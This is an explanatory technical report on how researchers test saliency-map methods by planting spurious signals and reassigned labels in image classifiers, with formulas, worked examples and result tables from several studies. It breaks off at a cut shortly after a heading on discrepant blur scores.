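# Testing saliency maps by planting spurious signals and label errors in image classifiers

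## Saliency maps and why researchers test them on broken models

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bird". Its answer is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which compute the scores through many layers of simple units. Training sets the weights of those units by fitting them to labelled examples. Nobody writes the rule that turns pixels into scores, and the finished network has millions of weights, too many for a person to work out the rule by inspecting them.

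A feature attribution, or saliency map, is an attempt to recover part of that rule for a single picture. It gives each pixel or region a number for how much it mattered to the score of a chosen class, and software usually displays the numbers as a heat map. Such a map is a post hoc explanation, meaning that it is produced for a model that is already trained and was not designed to be interpretable. Researchers often recommend the maps for debugging. If a developer sees from the map that the network relied on something it should have ignored, they can correct the data or the model. Testing whether maps can do this job requires a model with a known fault, so researchers deliberately built such models for the founding experiments of 2020 to 2022.

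### How the methods work

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that the classifier gives to class $c$ on image $x$. The simplest attribution is the gradient map:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry is the rate at which the class score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. Many implementations keep only the absolute value, which discards whether the score would rise or fall. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, and that a few extreme pixels could leave the rest of the map almost black unless their values were capped at the 99th percentile. The picture therefore depends partly on display settings unrelated to the classifier.

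Raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues traced one possible cause by moving an image a tiny distance, too small for a person to see, and watching the gradient at a single pixel swing widely along the way. Their remedy is to average over the neighbourhood:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The method makes $n$ copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well in the experiments, and using more than 50 copies changed little.

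Averaging does not cure a second weakness, saturation. Suppose that the score rises from 0 to 1 as some feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1 however large the feature becomes. If the feature has the value 3, its gradient is zero, although the whole score depends on it. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by comparing the image with a baseline $x'$, often an all-black picture:

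$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method fades the picture in from the baseline, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in value. In the example the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 after that, so the average is 1/3 and the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full score. More generally, the attributions of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. But multiplying by the change in value means that, with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however heavily the classifier relies on it. Smilkov and colleagues raised the same worry about any map that multiplies gradients by pixel values, since such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

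Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient computation by discarding negative values at each rectifier (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input) as it works backwards through the network, so only positive influences reach the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels, whose scores should then sum to the output score.

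LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, records how the class probability changes, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the patch scores. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also fits a simple local model, but does so to estimate the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which yields a coarse map of regions rather than pixels.

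### The wolf in the snow and the horse with the tag

Two demonstrations did much to spread the belief that such maps help people find faults. The earlier one comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on these photographs, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

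Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's maps for the same pictures. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

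These changes are large, but the maps may not fully explain them. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without maps, so part of the shift may come from the second look. Twelve students had already suspected the snow before seeing the maps, and the two errors were evidence for it. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so it is unclear whether the maps would have lowered their trust in a good model too.

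The second demonstration is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the facial expressions of the people asking them, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). The name now covers any model that solves a task through an unintended cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that summarises local image statistics. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs.

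The network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened its "horse" prediction but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

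This is better evidence for the usefulness of maps than the wolf study, because nobody had planted the tag and it had sat unnoticed in a popular dataset for almost a decade. In a less encouraging case from the same paper, the deep network had a shortcut of its own. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added at the image borders to make pictures square. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only when a clustering algorithm sorted the same maps into groups that reflected different strategies.

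A map therefore helps someone find a fault only if it contains a sign of the fault and the person recognises that sign. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites both demonstrations as sources of the popular belief that maps help people find faults. It contrasts them with a group of studies in which practitioners and researchers struggled to find spurious signals using explanations. A spurious signal is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task, such as the snow or the source tag.

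### Why an ordinary model supplies no answer key

Suppose a saliency map of a horse photograph highlights the grass. The classifier may rely on the grass, in which case the map is right and the classifier has a problem, or it may rely on the horse, in which case the map is wrong. Researchers can't tell which is true from the map or the classifier's accuracy.

Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth, so they judged maps by eye. They checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, and whether, in a picture of a monkey and a spoon, the highlights for "monkey" stayed on the monkey. The first check assumes that the classifier uses the object, so it would penalize a map that correctly highlighted the snow for the wolf classifier. Smilkov and colleagues recognized this problem, since they allowed that the speckle in a raw gradient map might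 accurately reflect what the network does.

Researchers can get around the problem without planting anything. They can delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and check whether the class score falls, but *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) points to earlier work in which this kind of test ranked the methods inconsistently. They can also explain a model that is simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of the words that mattered. This is reassuring about LIME on small text models, but it is little evidence about deep networks that classify photographs.

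Planting a defect gives researchers a known correct answer for testing saliency maps on a deep network. An experimenter pastes a text tag onto every training picture of one class, trains the network, and confirms by a separate check that the network relies on the tag. A correct map of a tagged picture should then highlight the tag, whose location the experimenter knows. The map that a correct method should produce is called the ground-truth mask. In their 2022 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used only signals that occupy a definite part of the image, which makes the mask easy to draw.

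Scoring a saliency map against a mask that contains only the tag assumes that the network uses nothing else in the picture. A network that has learned to use the tag may still use the rest of the picture to some extent, and a map that accurately showed both would score lower for it.

Ribeiro and colleagues had in effect planted a defect when they chose wolf photos with snow in them. They also planted defects in a text simulation by adding ten artificial features. Each feature appeared in 10 percent of the examples of one class and 20 percent of the other during training and validation, but equally often in both classes at test time. The wolf study had no mask to score the map against and no normal model for comparison, both of which the later experiments added.

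### Three places where a bug can enter

Adebayo and colleagues organised their 2020 experiments around the steps of supervised learning. Training selects the weights $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L(X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}; \theta)$, which measures how badly the model's answers fit the labels. The trained model $f_\theta$ then computes an answer $f_\theta(x_{\text{test}})$ for a new input. A fault can enter through the training data, the weights or the new input, and they call these data, model and test-time contamination respectively.

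- **Training data.** The experimenters place every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, so that a network can sort the pictures without looking at the animals. Wrong labels belong to the same class of bug.
- **Model parameters.** A software error resets some layers of a trained network to random weights before anyone uses it.
- **Test inputs.** A network that has learned to tell ten breeds of dog apart receives a picture of a breed that it has never seen.

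There is a right place for the highlights when the fault is a planted background, but not when it is a reset layer or an unfamiliar breed. In those cases, researchers have to compare maps of the same picture from a healthy and a faulty model, or from models with suitable and unsuitable training. If the maps look the same, viewers cannot use them to detect the fault. If they differ, viewers might be able to, but someone who sees only the faulty model's map may still not recognise that anything is wrong.

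In a published review of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a 2020 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer called the scheme neither sound nor complete. It omits faults that arise when a network first learns from a poor collection of unlabelled data. It also leaves unclear whether adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, count as a fault of the data or of the model. Adebayo and colleagues concede that their categories cover only standard supervised learning and may not capture bugs with several causes at once. The scheme is still useful for sorting the image classifier experiments, since each of them breaks one thing at a time.

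### When two maps count as alike

Both kinds of test, against a mask or against another model's map, need a measure of likeness. The 2020 study used two. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2004 for judging image quality, compares two image patches $a$ and $b$ as follows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

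Here $\mu$ is mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two patches, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The terms in $\mu$ compare overall brightness, and the terms in $\sigma$ compare the pattern of light and dark. For a whole image, software computes the index in a small sliding window and averages the results. Identical images score 1 and unrelated noise scores close to 0. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

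Spearman rank correlation ignores the brightness values and looks only at their order. One ranks the $n$ pixels of each map from most to least important, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each pixel, and computes, if there are no ties:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when both maps rank the pixels in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

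The two measures can give opposite verdicts. Take two maps of ten pixels each, with two bright pixels and eight faint ones:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On a heat map, both would show two bright spots on a dark background, and hardly anyone could tell them apart. Their SSIM is 0.99, treating the ten pixels as a single window and using the usual constants. But the order of the eight faint pixels is reversed, so the squared rank differences add up to 168 and the rank correlation is 1 − 1008/990, or about −0.02.

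Something similar happens with real maps. Adebayo and colleagues computed gradient maps for pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, using one network trained to classify clothing and another trained only on handwritten digits. Over 190 pictures, the average SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.70, while the average rank correlation was 0.0013. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked what to conclude from these two numbers.

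The ten-pixel example suggests a partial answer. Rank correlation treats every pixel's rank equally, so many faint pixels can outweigh the few bright ones, and a value near zero does not prove that two maps differ on the pixels that matter. SSIM is closer to what a person sees, although another reviewer thought its use was ad hoc. People debug with saliency maps by looking at them, so SSIM is more relevant to whether the maps would help. By that measure, a network that had never been trained on clothing produced maps moderately similar to those of a network trained to recognise it.

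## How a defect is planted and how its effect on the model is checked

A network trained on images with a planted signal may not use that signal. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the cancer centre stamps the time in the corner of its images. Suppose that every cancer image carries the stamp and no other image does. A network could get every training label right by detecting the stamp. If the tumours are clear enough, it could do equally well by detecting them and ignoring the stamp. The training loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which feature the network learns to use. If the network relies on tumours, a saliency map that doesn't highlight the stamp is correct.

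A signal that is easy for a person to spot may be hard for a network to learn, or the network may rely more on something else in the picture. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture.

A network may use both the planted signal and the rest of the image. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained a network to distinguish ten kinds of scene, after pasting a dog into every image of a bamboo forest and into no others. The network recognised 97 percent of the test forests with a dog and 78 percent when the dog was left out. The drop shows that it had learned to use the dog, but it had also learned something about bamboo. Experimenters therefore have to check what the trained network does, and the strength of that check determines what they can require a saliency map to show.

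### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In their 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used about 5,000 photographs of dogs and 5,000 of birds, from collections that include an outline of each animal. They used the outlines to cut out the animals and paste them onto the sky and bamboo backgrounds. They then trained a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers on the resulting images. The same architecture reached 94 percent accuracy on the ordinary photographs.

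To check that the network had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on images of skies and bamboo forests without animals. It gave the answer that matched the background 97 percent of the time, the same as its accuracy on animals shown against their usual backgrounds. For their study with human participants, they made a similar dataset of ten dog breeds, each with its own setting, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs.

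The test with empty backgrounds shows that the background alone is enough to produce the answer, but not that the network ignores the animal when there is one. Showing that would require pictures in which the two cues disagree, such as a dog against a sky, and Adebayo and colleagues report no such test.

Two hypothetical networks each add up points and answer "bird" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. In network A, the background is worth 3 points (plus for sky, minus for bamboo) and the animal is worth 1 (plus for a bird, minus for a dog). In network B, the animal is worth 3 points and the background is worth 1.

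| Test picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sky with no animal | +3, "bird" | +1, "bird" |
| Bird on sky | +4, "bird" | +4, "bird" |
| Dog on sky | +2, "bird" | −2, "dog" |

Both networks would score 100 percent on empty backgrounds and on matching ones. Only the swapped picture shows that network B relies mainly on the animal. A correct map of network B would mostly highlight the bird, and a researcher who expected it to highlight the sky would wrongly mark it as a failure.

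Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same dataset, and it reached high accuracy on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on the two together. They concluded that the 2020 study was not justified in claiming that a correct map highlights only the background. Their result is good evidence that such a network learns something about the animals, but accuracy on each part alone doesn't show how much the network relies on the animal when a background is also present.

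### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blurred background

The 2022 experiments of Adebayo and colleagues used a check that does set the signal against the rest of the picture. They worked with three classification tasks:

- **Bone age.** The network assigns an X-ray of a child's hand to one of five stages, from infancy to post-puberty. The training set has 12,282 images.
- **Knee arthritis.** The network grades a knee X-ray from 0 to 4 for severity, using 5,778 training images.
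- **Dog breeds.** The network tells ten breeds apart, as in the 2020 study with participants.

In each task they added one signal to every training image of one class and left the other classes unchanged. The signal was a small tag with the hospital initials "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a Gaussian blur of the background. In the bone-age task, the tag went on the pre-puberty hands. They count the tag and the stripes as visible signals, which stand out to the eye, and the blur as non-visible. They trained a small six-layer network and a much deeper standard one, ResNet-50, and repeated the training five times from different random starting points.

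They then measured reliance with a spurious score. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the model assigns to image $x$, and $x_{+c}$ for the same image with signal $c$ added. If $j$ is the class that carried the signal in training, the score is:

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = \Pr\big[\,\hat{y}(x_{+c}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

It is the share of images that switch to class $j$ when the signal is added, counting only images that the model did not already assign to $j$.

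Suppose a model classifies 200 of 1,000 untagged hand X-rays as pre-puberty. Those 200 can't switch to pre-puberty, so the experimenter sets them aside and pastes the tag onto the other 800. If the model then classifies 720 of the 800 as pre-puberty, its spurious score is 720/800 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85, so this model counts as spurious.

If 40 of the 800 images switch, the score is 0.05. If 400 switch, the score is 0.5 and the model counts as neither spurious nor normal. A normal model must score below 0.1 for every pairing of a class with one of the three signals, which makes fifteen scores in a task with five classes. If the experimenter had also counted the 200 images that were set aside, the model with 40 switches would have shown 240 pre-puberty answers out of 1,000 and looked far more dependent on the tag than it is.

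This check is stronger than the one with empty backgrounds. The hand stays the same when the tag is added, so the tag must have caused any change in the model's answer. To change the answer, the tag also has to outweigh a hand that the model had just placed in another class, much as a swapped background would have to outweigh the animal.

The spurious score counts only changes in the model's answer, so it misses smaller changes in the class score. A tag could raise the pre-puberty score of every image without ever making it the highest, and the spurious score would be zero. Since a gradient map describes the class score, it could correctly show some sensitivity to the tag in a model classed as normal under the cut-off. The cut-offs are conventions, and Adebayo and colleagues do not list the scores of individual models, so readers can't tell whether a model classed as spurious scored 0.86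 or 1.00.

### Reassigning the labels so that the content is useless

A model might not use the stamp on the X-rays, because the tumours also predict the label. Zhou and colleagues therefore made the original image content useless for predicting the label.

With two classes, their method keeps each image's label with probability $r$ and flips it otherwise. Only then does it add the signal, according to the new label. Consider a classifier that looks only at the original content and would have been right about the old labels with probability $a$. It is right about a new label either because it was right and the label stayed, or because it was wrong and the label flipped:

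$$\text{accuracy on new labels} = ra + (1-r)(1-a) \le \max(r, 1-r)$$

When $r = 0.5$, the left side is 0.5 for every value of $a$, so even a perfect classifier of the original content does no better than guessing.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of common terns and half of Forster's terns. The experimenter labels each photograph "positive" or "negative" by coin toss and adds a watermark to the positives. A network that identifies the species perfectly gets about 500 of the new labels right, while one that uses the watermark can get all 1,000 right. Accuracy reliably above 50 percent on new photographs must therefore come from the watermark. The photographs have to be new because a network can memorise the labels of those it trained on.

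Luck could lift a content-only classifier above 50 percent on a small test set, and the binomial distribution limits how often that happens. If $N$ is the number of test images and $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$ is the ceiling for content alone, the chance of reaching accuracy $p$ or better without the signal is at most:

$$\sum_{n=pN}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

For 200 test images and $p^* = 0.5$, the chance of scoring at least 60 percent is about 0.3 percent, and the chance of scoring at least 95 percent is about $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$.

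The researchers collected bird photographs from Flickr, with 1,000 training and 100 test images per species. The five signals were the watermark ("IMG" followed by four random digits), blurring around the edges, darkening in the centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of random pixels. The researchers trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random signal and $r = 0.5$. Although the signal was the only thing that predicted the label, the networks did not always learn it well. Only 70 percent of the runs passed 95 percent accuracy, and the researchers tested the saliency maps on those alone.

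The same formula explains why an ordinary planted signal needs a separate check. Leaving the labels unchanged means setting $r = 1$, so a network could in principle reach 100 percent accuracy from content alone, and we can't tell from high accuracy which cue it used. At $r = 0.8$, content alone allows at most 80 percent. A network that scores 95 percent must then be using the signal, although it may be using the birds too.

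This certainty requires an artificial task. At $r = 0.5$ the labels are unrelated to the species, so the species can't help the network predict them. When developers suspect that a network relies on a hospital tag, the network could usually have learned from the real subject of the image as well. But the random labels make it hard to excuse a map that misses the watermark, because nothing else in the picture could account for the network's accuracy.

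### Labelling the same pictures by object or by scene

Yang and Kim's main design achieves something similar without random labels. They cut objects such as dogs, birds and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene in these same pictures. Every kind of object appeared equally often in every kind of scene, so neither label helped predict the other.

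They checked both networks by removing part of each picture:

| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10 percent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues object that pictures with a part missing are unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy might drop sharply partly because the input is unfamiliar. The balanced design addresses much of this objection, because the model's high accuracy on complete pictures could not have come from the irrelevant part.

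The scene network did slightly better with the objects gone, which suggests that they distracted it a little, so a correct map of that network may not give an object exactly zero attribution. Yang and Kim expect only that a method will give the object a higher average attribution in the object network than in the scene network, and they score the method by the difference. This comparison doesn't require a claim about how much a region matters in absolute terms, and it also detects a method that gives everything zero.

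They also varied the strength of the signal by pasting a dog into every picture of one scene class, then of two, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears in every class can't help the model tell them apart. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by about 19 points when no other scene had dogs, and by essentially nothing once seven or more classes had them. A good saliency method should show the dog becoming less important as more classes contain it.

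### How to draw the ground-truth mask

Most of the other tests compare a map with a ground-truth mask. For the tag and the stripes, Adebayo and colleagues marked only the pixels of the signal, and for the blur they marked the blurred background.

The 2020 study used two masks. The strict one gives the whole background full importance and the animal none. This is a crude standard, because a network may need only a patch of blue to recognise a sky, and a map that highlighted just that patch would match the mask poorly. Adebayo and colleagues therefore made a more lenient mask by computing a map of the empty background with the same attribution method and using it to weight the background part of the strict mask.

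The lenient mask also has a weakness, because it uses part of a method's output to judge that same method. A method that only traces edges and does not use the network at all would trace the same bamboo stalks with and without the dog, so its map would match the mask everywhere except on the dog. A high score against this mask therefore shows that a method treats the background consistently when an animal appears, but it is weaker evidence that the method has found what the network uses.

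Cutting out animals creates a further difficulty because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a background with a dog-shaped hole still shows that there is a dog. A map that outlines the dog may therefore mean that the network uses its shape, but some of the highlighted pixels would lie just outside the outline, where the mask counts them as background.

A network can also rely on the absence of a signal. Suppose that positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. The network could predict "negative" whenever the top is empty, and a correct map of a negative image would then highlight the empty top. That map would fail the test if the mask covered only the watermark at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using a mask that covers every region that any version of the signal could have changed. When only one class has a watermark, the mask for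 an unmarked image covers the area where the watermark would have been.

### Whether all the importance belongs on the signal

A network with a high spurious score may still use other parts of the image, but a mask of the signal alone assumes that it doesn't. Suppose a bone-age model gives a pre-puberty hand +1 point and any other hand −1, adds 3 points for a tag, and answers "pre-puberty" if the total is positive. A hand from another stage scores −1 without a tag and +2 with one, so adding the tag always switches the answer and the spurious score is 1.0. But in a tagged pre-puberty X-ray, the tag supplies 3 of the 4 points and the hand supplies 1, so an accurate map would put 75 percent of the importance on the tag and 25 percent on the hand. If the mask covered only the tag, this map would score lower than one that wrongly ignored the hand.

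Label reassignment at $r = 0.5$ comes closest to justifying such a mask, because the content then cannot improve accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore expect nearly all of the attribution to fall inside the region that the signal can change. They allow that a network that is not perfectly accurate may be slightly influenced by other features, but put this influence at 5 percent at most for the networks they tested.

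They say there is no standard answer for larger values of $r$, and they use the Shapley value to find a reasonable range. They calculate that at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit for a nearly perfect network's accuracy belongs to the signal. That is all of it at $r = 0.5$, at least 70 percent at $r = 0.8$ and at least half at $r = 1$. The last figure applies to a signal planted in correctly labelled images, where the content and the signal can each predict the label. The Shapley value shares credit between features that carry the same information, so these figures depend on the dataset as well as the network. The figures still suggest that a map is not necessarily wrong if it gives part of its attribution to the animal or the hand.

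### Simulated tasks with several objects

All of these designs plant a single signal, but a network may combine several parts of a picture. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) tests that case with simple images. Each is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels that may contain any combination of a white letter (A or B), a large white box and a small white box, all in random places. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, so there are twelve kinds of image.

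The researchers chose seven rules. For each, they labelled images by the rule and trained a network on them. They then tested the network on new images of every kind the rule covered. Because they could generate as many images as they liked, they could compare kinds that differed in one object and check whether that object changed the network's answer as the rule required.

The simplest rules depend on one object, such as "positive if the large box is present". Another rule is "positive if both boxes are present", for which a map of a positive image should highlight both boxes and avoid any letter. Some rules are conditional. In one, the label depends on the large box when the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. The objects a map should highlight then change from image to image, and the researchers listed which objects it should highlight and which it should avoid for each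 kind of image.

For some images, the list of objects to focus on is empty. Under the rule that requires both boxes, a picture with only the large box is negative because the small one is missing. The small box could have been anywhere, so there is no correct place for the map to highlight. Kim and colleagues can still penalise a map for highlighting a letter in such a picture.

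## Whether the maps show a planted signal the tester already knows about

A saliency map is most likely to pass a test when the image contains the planted signal and the tester knows where it is, because the tester only has to compare the map with the ground-truth mask. A method that fails this test is unlikely to help someone find an unknown fault.

### Fifteen methods and two masks

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on their network trained on images of birds against skies and dogs in bamboo forests. They applied 15 attribution methods to 190 images and used SSIM to compare each map with two masks. The strict mask covers the whole background. The relaxed mask weights the background by the same method's map of the scene without the animal.

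Three of the methods below have not appeared earlier in this report. Squared SmoothGrad squares every value in a SmoothGrad map. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the input, whereas SmoothGrad takes their average. Pattern Attribution is designed to separate the informative part of the input from noise and pass relevance back only through the informative part.

| Method | Strict mask | Relaxed mask |
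|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Pattern Attribution | 0.44 | 0.80 |

All 15 methods score between 0.78 and 0.98 on the relaxed mask, and Adebayo and colleagues took this as evidence that the maps identify the background. They said the strict mask gives similar evidence. That is fair for 13 of the methods, which score between 0.44 and 0.70 on that mask, but squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad score below 0.08. The standard errors are all below 0.05, so the choice of images does not explain the gap.

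The two methods that fail on the strict mask score highest on the relaxed one. This is odd, because squaring a map's values doesn't change how its pixels rank by absolute value. Squared SmoothGrad therefore favours the same pixels as SmoothGrad, which scores ten times as high on the strict mask.

Squaring a map changes its contrast. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a map gives a patch of background an even value of 0.2, squaring dims the patch to 0.04. The strict mask is pure white there, so the SSIM between the patch and the mask falls from 0.38 to 0.08. At least part of the low score therefore probably comes from the darkness of the map rather than a failure to find the background.

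Darkness has the opposite effect on the relaxed mask. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ in the SSIM formula make any two nearly black patches score as similar. With the usual constants, two unrelated patterns score 0.01 if each has a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.95 if the mean and standard deviation are both 0.005. The relaxed mask for VarGrad comes from VarGrad's own map, so if that map is mostly dark, a score of 0.98 may mainly reflect the darkness of both pictures.

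The claim that every method passes thus depends on a mask that bases the standard for each method partly on the method itself. Adebayo and colleagues also scored maps of random noise, which had an average SSIM of 0.000003 with the real maps. This shows that the real maps are not noise, but a dark map or one that only traced edges would also score above that baseline.

The scores on the strict mask are better evidence and suggest that most methods gave the background a good deal of importance. They don't show how much, since SSIM also responds to contrast and texture. A correct map wouldn't necessarily score 1, because the network may have used the animals too.

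### A text tag and a blurred background

The 2022 experiments had a firmer starting point, since the spurious score had confirmed that adding the signal changes the model's answer. Adebayo and colleagues called their measure for this test K-SSD, for Known Spurious Signal Detection:

$$\text{K-SSD} = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_{f_{\text{spu}}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\; x_{\text{gt}}\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{spu}}$ is the spurious model, $x_{\text{spu}}$ is an image containing the signal, $E$ is the attribution method and $x_{\text{gt}}$ is the ground-truth mask. A high value means that the map looks like the mask. They tested four methods:

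| Signal and task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, bone age | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Tag, dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Blur, bone age | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, knee arthritis | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Blur, dog breeds | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

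Every tag score is higher than every blur score. By Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, most tag scores show moderate or high similarity, while the blur scores show weak similarity or less. They report that the findings for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. Guided Backpropagation had the best tag score in every task, which they note is contrary to earlier findings, but it was also the method most prone to false alarms.

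The size of the mask may account for part of the difference. A tag covers a small area, so its mask is almost entirely black. A blank map would score 1 in every SSIM window that doesn't touch the tag. If 5 percent of the windows touched it, the blank map would score at least 0.95 overall, which is higher than any real method. The mask for the blur is white over the whole background, so the same blank map would score close to zero there. High scores are therefore easier to reach for the tag than for the blur, and comparing the two directly exaggerates the difference in how well the maps work.

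Blur also presents a problem that no choice of mask would solve, because a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters. For example, if a network recognises beagles by the blurred background behind them, a correct map for a photograph of a beagle on a lawn highlights the lawn. The same map would be correct for a network that relied on grass, the colour green or the brightness of the lower half of the picture. A tester who already suspects the blur can read the map only as weak support, because the other explanations fit it equally well. A tester who doesn't suspect the blur would probably conclude that the network relies on grass.

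When a saliency map highlights a tag, such as the letters "MGH" in the corner of an X-ray, the location is nearly enough to show that the network relies on the tag, because the highlighted area contains nothing else. A tester still wouldn't know whether the network reads the letters or responds to any small white shape, but either way it is relying on something unrelated to the patient's bones.

### Two sets of numbers for the blur

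The blur results contain an unresolved discrepancy. Adebayo and colleagues posted a longer version of the paper in December 2022, and its appendix contains a second set of scores for the bone-age models. The paper labels these scores "SISM-GT" but doesn't define the term. It seems to stand for a spurious image and a spurious model compared with the ground truth, which is also what K-SSD measures.

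| Bone-age model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
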